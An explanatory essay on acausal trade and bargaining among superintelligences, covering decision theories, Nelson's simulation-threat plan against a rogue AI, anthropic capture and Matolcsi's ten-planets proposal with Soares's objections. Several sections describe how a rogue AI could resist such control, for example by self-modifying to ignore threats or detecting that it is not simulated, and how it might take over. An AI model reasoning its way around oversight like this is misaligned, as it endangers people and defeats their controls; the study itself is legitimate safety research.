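# Acausal trade and bargaining among superintelligences in early AI-risk thought

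## What acausal trade is

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who have no contact with each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do likewise. The idea developed from about 2007 among people who worried about advanced AI. Some wrote on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, and later on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that opened in 2009. Others worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, or at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent very large-scale suffering.

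Most of these writers expected a single AI to end up controlling the future. It is strange, then, that they studied trade, since an AI without rivals seems to have nobody to bargain with.

### A single ruler and its values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) named the expected outcome a "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that good enough surveillance and security technology might make it permanent. The definition only rules out rivals within reach, so many singletons could exist at once if they were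 too far apart to affect one another.

AI looked like the quickest route to superintelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines clever enough to improve themselves find further improvements and soon far surpass humans. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave reasons to expect such an explosion to be fast. If software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody writes the right program there may be plenty of hardware to run many copies at high speed. Humans may also be the dumbest species capable of building a technological civilisation, in which case the human level is not a natural stopping point. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that diminishing returns would slow the explosion.

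Rapid AI progress doesn't by itself produce a single winner. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, debated whether it would in *Total Tech Wars* and the posts around it in 2008. Yudkowsky held that gains would stay local because AI programs built on different architectures can hardly share what they learn, so the first system to improve itself would keep its compounding gains. If that system had no humane values, it would choose 1,000 units of utility from taking over the universe over 10 from sharing technology and trading. Hanson replied that any technology can look winner-take-all if everybody expects everybody else to treat it that way, so the claim that AI is far more so than earlier technologies needs a very good argument. Yudkowsky's payoffs don't provide one, because they assume that the AI is already able to take over, and whether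 any AI would be was the point in dispute.

If one AI is going to decide everything, its goals matter a great deal. The standard example of getting them wrong is the paperclip maximiser, a powerful AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The early writers hoped instead to build an AI with the goal Yudkowsky (2004) sketched in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which was to do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would correct for this kind of mistake on much larger questions and for everyone at once. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, weighing how strong and settled those wishes are, so a firm preference among 10% of humanity might counter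 a muddled one among 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Under CEV, an AI's instructions come only from humans. Once in charge, such an AI would control every star within reach, and nobody would be near enough to offer it anything or threaten it. That leaves the minds out of reach, including the other singletons that Bostrom's definition allows. Could an AI have any reason to do something for a distant AI when neither will ever learn what the other did? The answer depends on an old dispute about what counts as a reason for acting.

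### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma with a copy

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the usual version. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

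Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. It cannot now change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so it takes both. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it had taken. It should expect $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000) on learning that it had taken one box, but only $11,000 ($1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) on learning that it had taken both, so it takes one.

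In the second problem the predictor gives way to a twin. Two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect without any communication. These are the payoffs, with the agent's own listed first:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

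Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, so a causal agent defects. Its twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000. An evidential agent takes its own cooperation as strong evidence that its twin will cooperate too, so both cooperate and each gets $1 million. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place.

An evidential agent can favor cooperating even if the twin's choice doesn't always match its own. If the choices match with probability *q*, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and defecting is worth $1,000 × *q* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *q*), so cooperating is worth more when *q* exceeds 0.5005. The required probability is higher when there is less to gain from cooperating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection,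 and if only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, *q* has to exceed 0.75. In the paper's example, the opponent matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a third rule, updateless decision theory, on LessWrong in 2009. An agent using it follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. Like evidential theory, it recommends taking one box and cooperating, but for a different reason. The agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of every copy and every accurate prediction of its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory works in much the same way, and both belong to a family called logical decision theories, along with Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with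 two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but it makes no sense to imagine one answer changing while the other stays the same. Similarly, a predictor who models an agent well is in effect running the same computation as the agent.

The updateless and evidential rules part company when the agent already knows how things turned out. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing it there. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer tell it anything about the contents. An updateless agent takes one, because only agents with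 that policy get to see a full box. (The same habit makes it pay up in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money on the strength of what she would have given had a coin landed the other way.)

| | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

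Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a well-known weakness of evidential reasoning with the smoking lesion problem. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A simple evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't protect it from cancer. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision. Some philosophers have refined evidential theory so that it also recommends smoking, but the refined theory then recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The smoking lesion matters for acausal trade because a distant mind's behaviour might likewise correlate with an agent's own without depending on how the agent decides.

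These arguments have not persuaded most academic decision theorists, for whom causal decision theory is standard, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge. Many of them hold that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself, and that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for the act it predicts, however they arrive at it, and that anyone can take one box. This won't persuade someone who thinks the contents of the box are beyond anyone's control by the time of choosing. But the early AI writers were asking how to design an agent. If the agent will later play against its own copy, its designer does better, even on causal grounds, to write a decision rule that cooperates, because the same code goes into both players.

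### From copies to strangers

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued from such cases that agents who reason alike should expect to choose alike, and so should cooperate. He called this superrationality. He illustrated it with a game in which twenty strangers who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion-dollar prize. If exactly one asks, that player gets it; otherwise nobody gets anything. If the players all reason alike and each makes a definite choice, either all of them ask or none do, and nobody wins. Their best strategy is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives a 38% chance that somebody wins.

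Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, supplied the acausal reading in the book *Good and Real* (2006), which argues that people sometimes have a choice about things their actions do not cause. Drescher imagines a deterministic universe whose state a billion years ago counts as a "P-state" if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up now. Raising the hand makes it true that the ancient state was a P-state, without changing the past or sending anything back in time. If the hand were down, the past would have been different, and Drescher thinks that choice depends on this "would be if" relation. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, one player's cooperation likewise entails the other's without causing it. Drescher saw something close to the golden rule in this, and added that the person someone helps need not be the person who helps them.

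Hofstadter's players and Drescher's are alike, or at least solve the same problem in the same way. Acausal trade does not require this. Joshua Fox, who did most of the work on LessWrong's reference article about the subject, describes it as going one step further because the two agents may differ in their goals and in how they are built, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. They rely on accurate prediction instead of similarity.

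In an invented example, two AIs, A and B, rule regions of space that can never affect each other. A wants as many paperclips as possible and B as many stamps, and each values its favourite object wherever it exists. A's region is poor in metal and rich in wood, so A can make either 10 units of paperclips or 100 units of stamps. B's region is the reverse. If each makes what it wants itself, both get 10 units. If each makes what the other wants, both get 100. If both make paperclips, A gets 110 and B gets nothing. The two strangers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Fox's own example has the same structure, with one agent that mainly needs time and another that mainly needs space, either of which may find itself in surroundings that suit the other.

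A cannot be sure that B exists or that B will predict its choice correctly. Let *p* be the probability that B exists and makes paperclips exactly when it predicts that A is making stamps, and let *q* be the probability that B predicts correctly. If A makes stamps, it should expect 100*pq* units of paperclips, all in B's region. If A makes paperclips, it should expect 10 of its own, plus 100*p*(1 − *q*) from B in case B exists and wrongly predicts stamps. Stamps are the better choice when *p*(2*q* − 1) is greater than 0.1. If B's predictions are 90% accurate, A should trade when it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that such a partner exists. If they are less than 55% accurate, A should never trade, even if it is certain that such a partner exists.

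The example uses four conditions, and the trade fails without any one of them:

1. Each agent believes that the other probably exists. How probable it has to be depends on what the trade would bring.
2. Each can predict the other well enough. A has to work out what B wants and how B chooses, and B has to do the same for A.
3. Each cares about what happens where the other is. If A valued only the paperclips in its own region, B's hundred would be worthless to it.
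4. Each makes its act depend on its prediction of the other. If B made paperclips no matter what, A would have no reason to make stamps.

The last condition excludes causal decision theorists. If A is one, it treats B's output as fixed and makes paperclips, for a sure gain of 10. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that cooperating with such an agent would be foolish, since it will not reciprocate. Two evidential agents, however, can cooperate if each thinks it likely that they will reach the same decision.

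The obvious objection is that A could cheat by letting B commit itself and then, at the last moment, making paperclips after all. Fox replies that a partner able to predict A would predict this too. That is right, but it depends entirely on the second condition, which is the hardest to believe. Newcomb's predictor has studied the agent. Computer programs that can read one another's source code can do better still, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes some that cooperate once they have proved that the opponent will. A has nothing of B's to read, so it has to reason from general principles about what kinds of minds are likely to exist and how they decide. On Fox's account, it then divides its help among many possible partners in proportion to their probability. Fox concedes that when goals and resources are complicated, an agent may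 be unable to identify any particular partner with a meaningful chance of existing. One reader of the article found it confusing and full of dubious assertions. Another asked whether it amounted to more than maximising expected value over unobservable parts of the universe.

A second objection is that it makes no sense to care about places one can never visit. Fox replies that people care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries, and even of people long dead, and this seems to me common sense.

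### Where the partners come from

Two premises gave reason to expect that trading partners exist. One is that the universe is very large. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a later treatment of the subject, cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark for the claim that there is probably a large or infinite universe with vast numbers of civilisations in parts that cannot affect each other. These parts could simply be regions of ordinary space too far apart for light to cross between them. Somewhere in a universe like that, there will be other superintelligences with almost any goal. But this abundance makes it harder for an agent to find suitable partners, because it has to estimate which goals are common and which of the agents that hold them would trade. Trade could be worthwhile even if neither region is better suited to producing what the other wants. If a goal has diminishing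 returns within one region, an agent with that goal does better with a modest share of many regions than with the whole of one.

The other premise is that an agent may be inside a simulation. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation survives long enough to run large numbers of simulations of its ancestors, almost no civilisation that survives that long chooses to run them, or people with experiences like ours are almost certainly living in one. A new AI could apply the same reasoning to itself. The same possibility arises in Newcomb's problem, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the predictor may work by simulating the agent on a computer. An agent in front of the boxes might then be the simulated one, whose choice does determine what goes into the box.

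A simulator can reward or switch off the mind it is running, so part of their interaction is causal, and even a causal decision theorist inside the simulation has a reason to consider the simulator's wishes. Simulation also gives a distant mind the means to do harm as well as good. In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, and both expect to end up better off than if neither had considered the other. In a threat, or extortion, one side commits itself to harming the other unless the other complies, even though doing so would leave it worse off too. The target would have been better off if the threatener had never thought of the target at all.

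## Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI with simulations

In 2007 Rolf Nelson, a contributor to SL4, proposed to threaten an AI that nobody had built yet. Because the AI would be too powerful for any human to stop, Nelson planned to punish a simulated copy of it in a different future where humanity had built a good AI instead. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, lists several attempts to influence future AIs by publishing something for them to read, and calls Nelson's the most explicit.

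### The promise

Nelson asked readers to pretend that only two futures were possible. In one, somebody builds a strong "friendly" AI, one with goals that are good for humanity, in 2040, and all is well. In the other, somebody accidentally releases a strong rogue AI in 2040 whose only goal is to perform a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole internet, invented self-replicating nanobots, and is about to turn Earth into computing hardware. It is not hostile to people, but they will die as a side effect. Nelson also supposed that nobody could do anything before 2040 to make the good future more likely. The remaining question was what a person in 2007 could do about the bad one.

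Nelson's answer was to make a loud public promise:

1. If the friendly AI arrives, Nelson will wait until things settle down, say until 2050, and then ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead.
2. The copy will have the goals, beliefs and observations that the real rogue AI would have had, so it cannot tell that it is a copy. It will run until it thinks it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
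3. If it goes ahead, Nelson will pull the plug, and it will never finish C.
4. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, Nelson will let it finish.

In the bad future, there is no friendly AI and nobody can shut the rogue AI down. The rogue AI has read the promise along with the rest of the internet, and a simulated copy of it would see everything it sees. It might therefore be the copy, in which case it would lose the only thing it wants by destroying humanity.

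Nelson expected a superintelligence to think of better offers than a human could, so Nelson added a second promise. In 2050, Nelson would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best on the rogue AI if made in 2007, and would then act as if that had been the original promise.

### When the AI gives in

A commenter on LessWrong later expressed the AI's choice as an inequality. Let *Pg* be the probability that the AI completes C if it spares humanity, and *Pb* the probability if it takes everything. *Pb* is a little higher, because the AI would have more hardware and no humans would be left to switch it off. Let *Pn* be the AI's credence that it is not in a simulation.

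If the AI spares humanity, its chance of success is *Pg* either way, because the simulators let a well-behaved copy finish. If it takes everything, its chance is *Pb* in reality and zero in a simulation, or *Pb* × *Pn* overall. It therefore destroys humanity only if

*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

Put the other way round, the threat works when the AI's credence that it is in a simulation is greater than 1 − *Pg*/*Pb*.

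Suppose, for illustration, that *Pg* is 0.98 and *Pb* is 0.99 for the calculating AI. The threat then works if the AI thinks there is slightly more than a 1% chance that it is in a simulation. At 5%, taking everything would give it a 94% chance of finishing C (0.99 × 0.95), compared with 98% if it spares people. Calculating C to 400 places is a resource-satiable goal, meaning that a small share of the available resources satisfies it almost completely, so the AI loses very little by leaving Earth alone.

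A paperclip maximiser would give up a great deal by accepting Nelson's promise, which requires the rogue AI to become friendly and leave most of the universe to humanity. If *Pg* and *Pb* are measured not as probabilities but as fractions of the paperclips the whole universe could yield, and the AI, once friendly, still devotes a thousandth of the universe to paperclips, then *Pg* is 0.001 and *Pb* is close to 1. The AI therefore gives in only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. Even this threshold assumes that the simulators reward a well-behaved copy with just as many paperclips.

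### Dr Evil's duplicate

The AI's credence that it is in a simulation matters a lot, but the right credence is not obvious. The philosopher Adam Elga had already asked a similar question about a human in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy Earth with a bomb, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading this message. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the force will torture him.

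Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender. Someone who knows that several people in the world are in a state that feels exactly like their own should think they are equally likely to be any of them. Dr Evil should therefore think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate, and his plans are not worth that risk of torture.

The argument for equal credence uses a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. On heads they let only Al wake up, and on tails they let only the duplicate wake up. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. In a second case, both men wake up whatever the result, and Al then learns only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga holds that this is the same evidence about the coin, so Al should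 again give heads a 10% chance. If *a* is Al's credence that he is Al before he learns this, the chance he should now give heads is 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)), which equals 10% only when *a* is one half.

In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and become incoherent in some paradoxical cases. Other critics call the argument for equal credence circular, because one of its steps holds only for someone who already accepts equal credence.

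Even if Elga is right about Dr Evil, his principle does not cover Nelson's AI, because it applies only to people who exist in the same world. Elga calls a version without that limit absurd, since it would make being a brain in a vat as likely as ordinary life. Nelson's real rogue AI and its simulated copy belong to different possible futures, only one of which happens. The AI therefore has to judge how likely the good future was, and it is debatable whether a thousand copies should worry it more than one. Counting copies makes more sense if both futures exist, either as parallel branches of a quantum universe or on distant planets in a very large one.

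Elga was also uneasy because the conclusion meant that Earth's fate might depend on a "brain race". Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all with experiences like his and all due for torture if they surrendered. On reading the message, he would think that he was probably one of those brains, and he would hold firm. The defence force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions. Nelson, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), guessed that Elga would not really surrender in Dr Evil's place, but admitted that nobody could test the guess.

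### How the AI could escape

Nelson thought the plan would probably fail, but that it might be worth trying given what was at stake. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or it might reason badly and dismiss them. Programmers who believed their own world was real might build that belief into the AI as an axiom, and an AI that arose by evolution might have acquired the same axiom because it was useful. In all these cases the AI would be making a mistake by its own standards, because AIs in its position would on average do better if they took seriously the possibility that they were in a simulation.

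Nelson also described AIs that could resist without making a mistake. One that used something like evidential decision theory might create many simulated copies of itself, as Dr Evil could with his brains in vats. Another might have goals explicitly about things outside any simulation. A third might aim never to give in to manipulation, however much this set back its other goals.

A LessWrong commenter suggested that the AI could also commit first. Before looking at the outside world, it would modify itself so that it could not understand threats like Nelson's. A faithful copy would do the same, so Nelson would be punishing an AI that could not have responded to the threat. Nelson could respond by promising to punish such copies anyway. If the AI foresees this before modifying itself, its choice follows the same inequality as before, because modifying itself gives it *Pb* × *Pn* and staying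 as it is gives it *Pg*. It cannot improve its estimate of *Pn* by looking around, since a perfect simulation looks just like reality. This response works only if Nelson would go on punishing copies that nothing could deter. Later writers treated separately the wider question of whether an agent should simply ignore all threats.

Other commenters argued about whether events in a simulation should matter to the AI. One said the AI should defy such a threat. On this view, a simulated copy wants the same things as the original and cannot affect the real world, so it should accept its punishment for the original's sake. This works for an agent that cares only about the real world, but Nelson's AI wants C calculated, and a calculation inside a simulation is still a real calculation. Simulated paperclips, however, may not count as paperclips. A paperclip maximiser could then reason that it should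 go ahead if it is real, and that nothing it does matters if it is in a simulation.

One commenter gave an example with numbers, in which an agent thinks it 50% likely that it is in a simulation:

| | If real | If in a simulation | Average | Average if simulated results count for a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | +10 | 0 | about −5 |
| Defy | +50 | −100 | −25 | about +25 |

The agent should comply if it cares equally about both cases, and defy if it cares almost entirely about the real one.

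Another objection was that there are too many possible rogue AIs to simulate, since one might want the digits of pi and another a large prime number. The reply was that the friendly AI can simulate a random sample, instead of all of them, from roughly the range of AIs that humans might have built. If the sample matches the true frequencies, an AI with an unusual goal is as rare in the simulations as in reality, so it is as likely as any other AI to be in a simulation. How closely the sample has to match those frequencies became the hardest question in the later debate.

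The plan also assumes that the simulators have enough computing power to run a convincing simulation of Earth. A clever AI might notice small discrepancies, or work out that its universe could not contain such detailed simulations. But an AI that has only lived in a simulation would not know how much detail to expect, and the simulators could edit its memory whenever it became suspicious. The objector doubted that it would be easy to edit the memory of a mind that keeps changing its own design.

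### From threat to trade

Other members of SL4 reworked Nelson's plan as a form of cooperation in which friendly and rogue AIs simulate one another and neither side gains by moving first. The rogue AI spares humanity in the future where it wins, and in return the friendly AI carries out the rogue AI's calculation in the future where humanity wins. This could work even if the rogue AI were certain that its world is real, as long as it believed the friendly AI would keep its side of the bargain and cared about what happens in the other future.

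Bostrom returned to the simulation version in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave as the simulators would want. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, lists anthropic capture among ways to limit what an AI does, along with "boxing" it off from the outside world and setting tripwires that shut it down if it crosses a boundary.

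Turchin saw it as an advantage that anthropic capture doesn't require anybody to have made a promise. A rogue AI might doubt that humans would ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to it in 2050, or that the friendly AI could model the rogue one accurately. In his message, Turchin instead tells the AI that it may be inside a simulation within a simulation, and that unknown simulators at some level may be testing whether it is benevolent. He asks it to spend about a millionth of its resources on humanity. Turchin estimated that publishing the message would raise humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point.

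But without a promise, the AI has to guess what the simulators want. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says there is no particular reason to think they would care what the AI does to humans. An alien might just as well be upset if the AI let humans live. Turchin had answered a similar objection by pointing out that an AI that spares people can still kill them later, but can't undo killing them. That gives the AI a reason to wait, but waiting would leave humans in control of resources that, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, would be especially useful to an AI when it is starting to expand.

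The supplement mainly argues against a cruder plan that its writers had heard from AI researchers, which is to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. They expect the AI to notice when it has, because the real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and a computer game like Minecraft is not. If a superintelligent AI made a trade on the stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day, and its operators could hardly fake those. This argument is convincing for simulations that present-day companies could build, but it has little bearing on what a civilisation with whole galaxies of computers could build, which is the kind of simulator Nelson had in mind.

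### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi gave the most detailed version of the plan in a 2024 LessWrong post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposed that if humanity ever builds a well-behaved superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. Whenever an AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators would watch what it does.

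To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and commit itself, in its own code, to letting humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real before making the commitment, the most it can expect is a server to run on. An AI in the real world that made the same commitment would be free to take over the rest of the universe. It would eventually become confident that it had never been in a simulation, but by then it could no longer harm the humans on Earth.

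Unlike Nelson's plan, this one could appeal to a paperclip maximiser. Matolcsi asks for one planet, whereas Nelson asked for nearly everything, and he offers real planets in return, so it doesn't matter whether the AI values simulated paperclips. By accepting, the AI gains ten planets with probability *s* and loses one with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is its credence that it is in a simulation. It should accept when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above 1/11 (about 9%). Matolcsi wanted the simulators to run enough simulations to push *s* well above 50%. For example, if half of all civilisations succeed and each of those runs two simulations in which an AI takes over, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, and *s* is two-thirds.

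Humanity could ask for more from an AI that, like Nelson's C, only wanted to survive or to complete some bounded task. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI its goal if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. If it merely spared humanity, it would have a 50% chance of getting what it wanted, and if it harmed people needlessly, its chance would be at most 25%.

By sparing Earth, the AI might lose more than a single planet. Using Earth as a factory might let it expand sooner, and each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe is lost this way each year, and thought that competition from expanding aliens might raise the figure to one part in a hundred million. Humanity could still compensate the AI for that loss. Matolcsi was less confident about other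 risks. The AI might refuse to take simulations seriously, or it might accept the deal and still kill a great many people while taking over, because seizing power before humans or other AIs could stop it would matter far more to it than losing part of the reward.

### Whether anyone would pay

Some commenters doubted that people today could commit their descendants to such a deal. One compared it to a child promising to spend all their money on comic books if they ever got rich. Matolcsi replied that the child might well keep the promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the money. Another answer was that even a 50% chance that the descendants would follow through would make the deal worth taking for the AI.

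Elga's brain race came up again, because a victorious rogue AI could also simulate young AIs and reward the ones that ignored humans. If humanity had only a tiny chance of winning, the rogue AIs across all possible futures would have far more resources for this than the surviving humans. The commenter who raised the problem compared it to two people fighting over a pie, where someone with a small chance of winning can bargain for only a similarly small share, and no number of simulations will change this. Matolcsi thought a small share would be enough, because people who want to save Earth would give up many planets for it, whereas an AI that values every planet equally would not give up many planets to gain one. The rogue AIs would therefore find it hard to outbid the humans. Matolcsi also accepted that an ideal maximiser would respond only to the total reward, so one simulation with a reward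 of ten million planets would work as well as a million with ten planets each. The large number of simulations was for AIs that reasoned less ideally.

The most persistent critic was Nate Soares of MIRI, whose earlier post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* had argued against the hope that a paperclip maximiser would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the survivors might be too rare to offer enough in trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, and some branches carry more weight than others. A 20% chance of survival need not mean that humanity survives in 20% of the branches that start from today. Humanity may already be doomed, or already safe, in nearly all of them, and the 20% may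 only reflect uncertainty about which. If saving a doomed world would take 75 quantum coin flips all landing the right way, the surviving branches have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one part in 40 billion trillion. The survivors could not secure a single star for the other branches even if they offered all the matter they had.

Matolcsi and another commenter replied that quantum events affect who is born and who falls ill. If one researcher's existence lowers the risk of disaster by one part in ten billion, and a chance event 35 years ago determined whether that researcher would exist, then the surviving branches must have vastly more weight than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi added that anyone who thought otherwise should give up AI safety and fund malaria nets. Soares agreed that 75 coin flips would very likely be enough if they started fifty years ago, but guessed that they wouldn't be if they started now.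 Survivors whose history split from ours long ago are more numerous, but they have many more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to care about this one.

### Finding the right AI

Soares's other main objection was that civilisations that survived elsewhere would struggle to identify precisely an AI they have never seen. By the time a civilisation has the exact code of the rogue AI that would kill it, it probably can no longer save itself. Survivors elsewhere have to guess, and most of their guesses will be AIs that never arise anywhere. If there are 2^*N* plausible candidates for every real one, only one simulation in 2^*N* is of an AI that exists, and the survivors would need exponentially many simulations to make a real AI doubt that it is real. Soares compared the task to working out the position of every particle in a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of its container.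 Producing a plausible-looking arrangement is easy, but it is extremely hard to produce one from which the gas would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

Matolcsi answered that the AI, like the simulators, doesn't know which kinds of AI really arise, so its own peculiarities are no evidence that it is real. In Matolcsi's example there are only two AIs, a paperclip maximiser and a corkscrew maximiser, and one of them is in a simulation. Neither knows which. Each is offered ten planets in exchange for one, to be paid only if it is the simulated AI. Both should accept, even though they are nothing like each other.

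To see how the two differ, suppose that a thousand kinds of rogue AI are conceivable but only ten ever arise, once each. The simulators can't tell which ten, so they simulate each of the thousand kinds once. An AI that doesn't know which ten arise either counts 1,000 simulated AIs and 10 real ones, and concludes that it is 99% likely to be in a simulation. An AI that somehow knows its kind is one of the ten counts one simulated AI of its kind and one real one, and puts the chance at 50%. If the simulators could simulate only a tiny fraction of the conceivable kinds, the second AI would put the chance close to zero.

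Soares thought that a real AI would, in effect, be in the second position. It would find that an ordinary history going back to the big bang is by far the simplest explanation of what it sees, and conclude that it is real. Simulated AIs of kinds that never arise would reason the same way and be wrong, but Soares did not think this should worry the real ones. Soares admitted that the step felt like an inelegant trick and that nobody has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about such things. Matolcsi saw no reason why a young AI should be better than a galactic civilisation's superintelligences at telling which worlds are real. Matolcsi seems to have the stronger case here, since the deal requires the AI to decide while it is still young. Neither persuaded the other, and each offered to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges.

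Soares did not rule out a rescue, but expected it to come from aliens in the same universe as the rogue AI. The AI might keep copies of human minds because it knew some aliens would pay for them. Some buyers might be kind and give those people a good life, while others would want them for their own purposes.

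## Trade between AIs in different possible worlds

The version of Nelson's plan that relies on trade requires the rogue AI to keep a bargain with a friendly AI, even though it knows that people tried to build that AI and failed. The argument for keeping the bargain rests on updateless reasoning and starts from a puzzle about money.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov imagined a visit from Omega, a being that never lies and always predicts people correctly. Omega has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the person it is visiting $10,000, but only if it predicted that they would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

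Paying now brings nothing in return. Before the toss, however, someone disposed to pay could expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and someone disposed to refuse could expect nothing. Anyone who knew of the offer before the toss would have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused. Nesov rules this out by having the player learn of the game only after the toss. He also rules out paying to earn future rewards, because Omega will never come back, and paying for the sake of parallel selves who collect the $10,000, because the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum universe.

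According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both say to refuse, and updateless decision theory says to pay. Commenters who agreed with paying argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a certain situation, you have to do it when the situation arises. Others replied that the toss was over and the chance of winning had gone. One commenter raised the stakes. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with whatever CEV recommends, and now it asks its host to blow up this one. By the same arithmetic, an updateless agent should agree. (Another commenter pointed out that anyone who seems to be receiving this offer has more likely gone insane.)

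Another comment introduced "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If someone will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. An updateless agent therefore needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns before making any observations, and its decision can depend on that prior.

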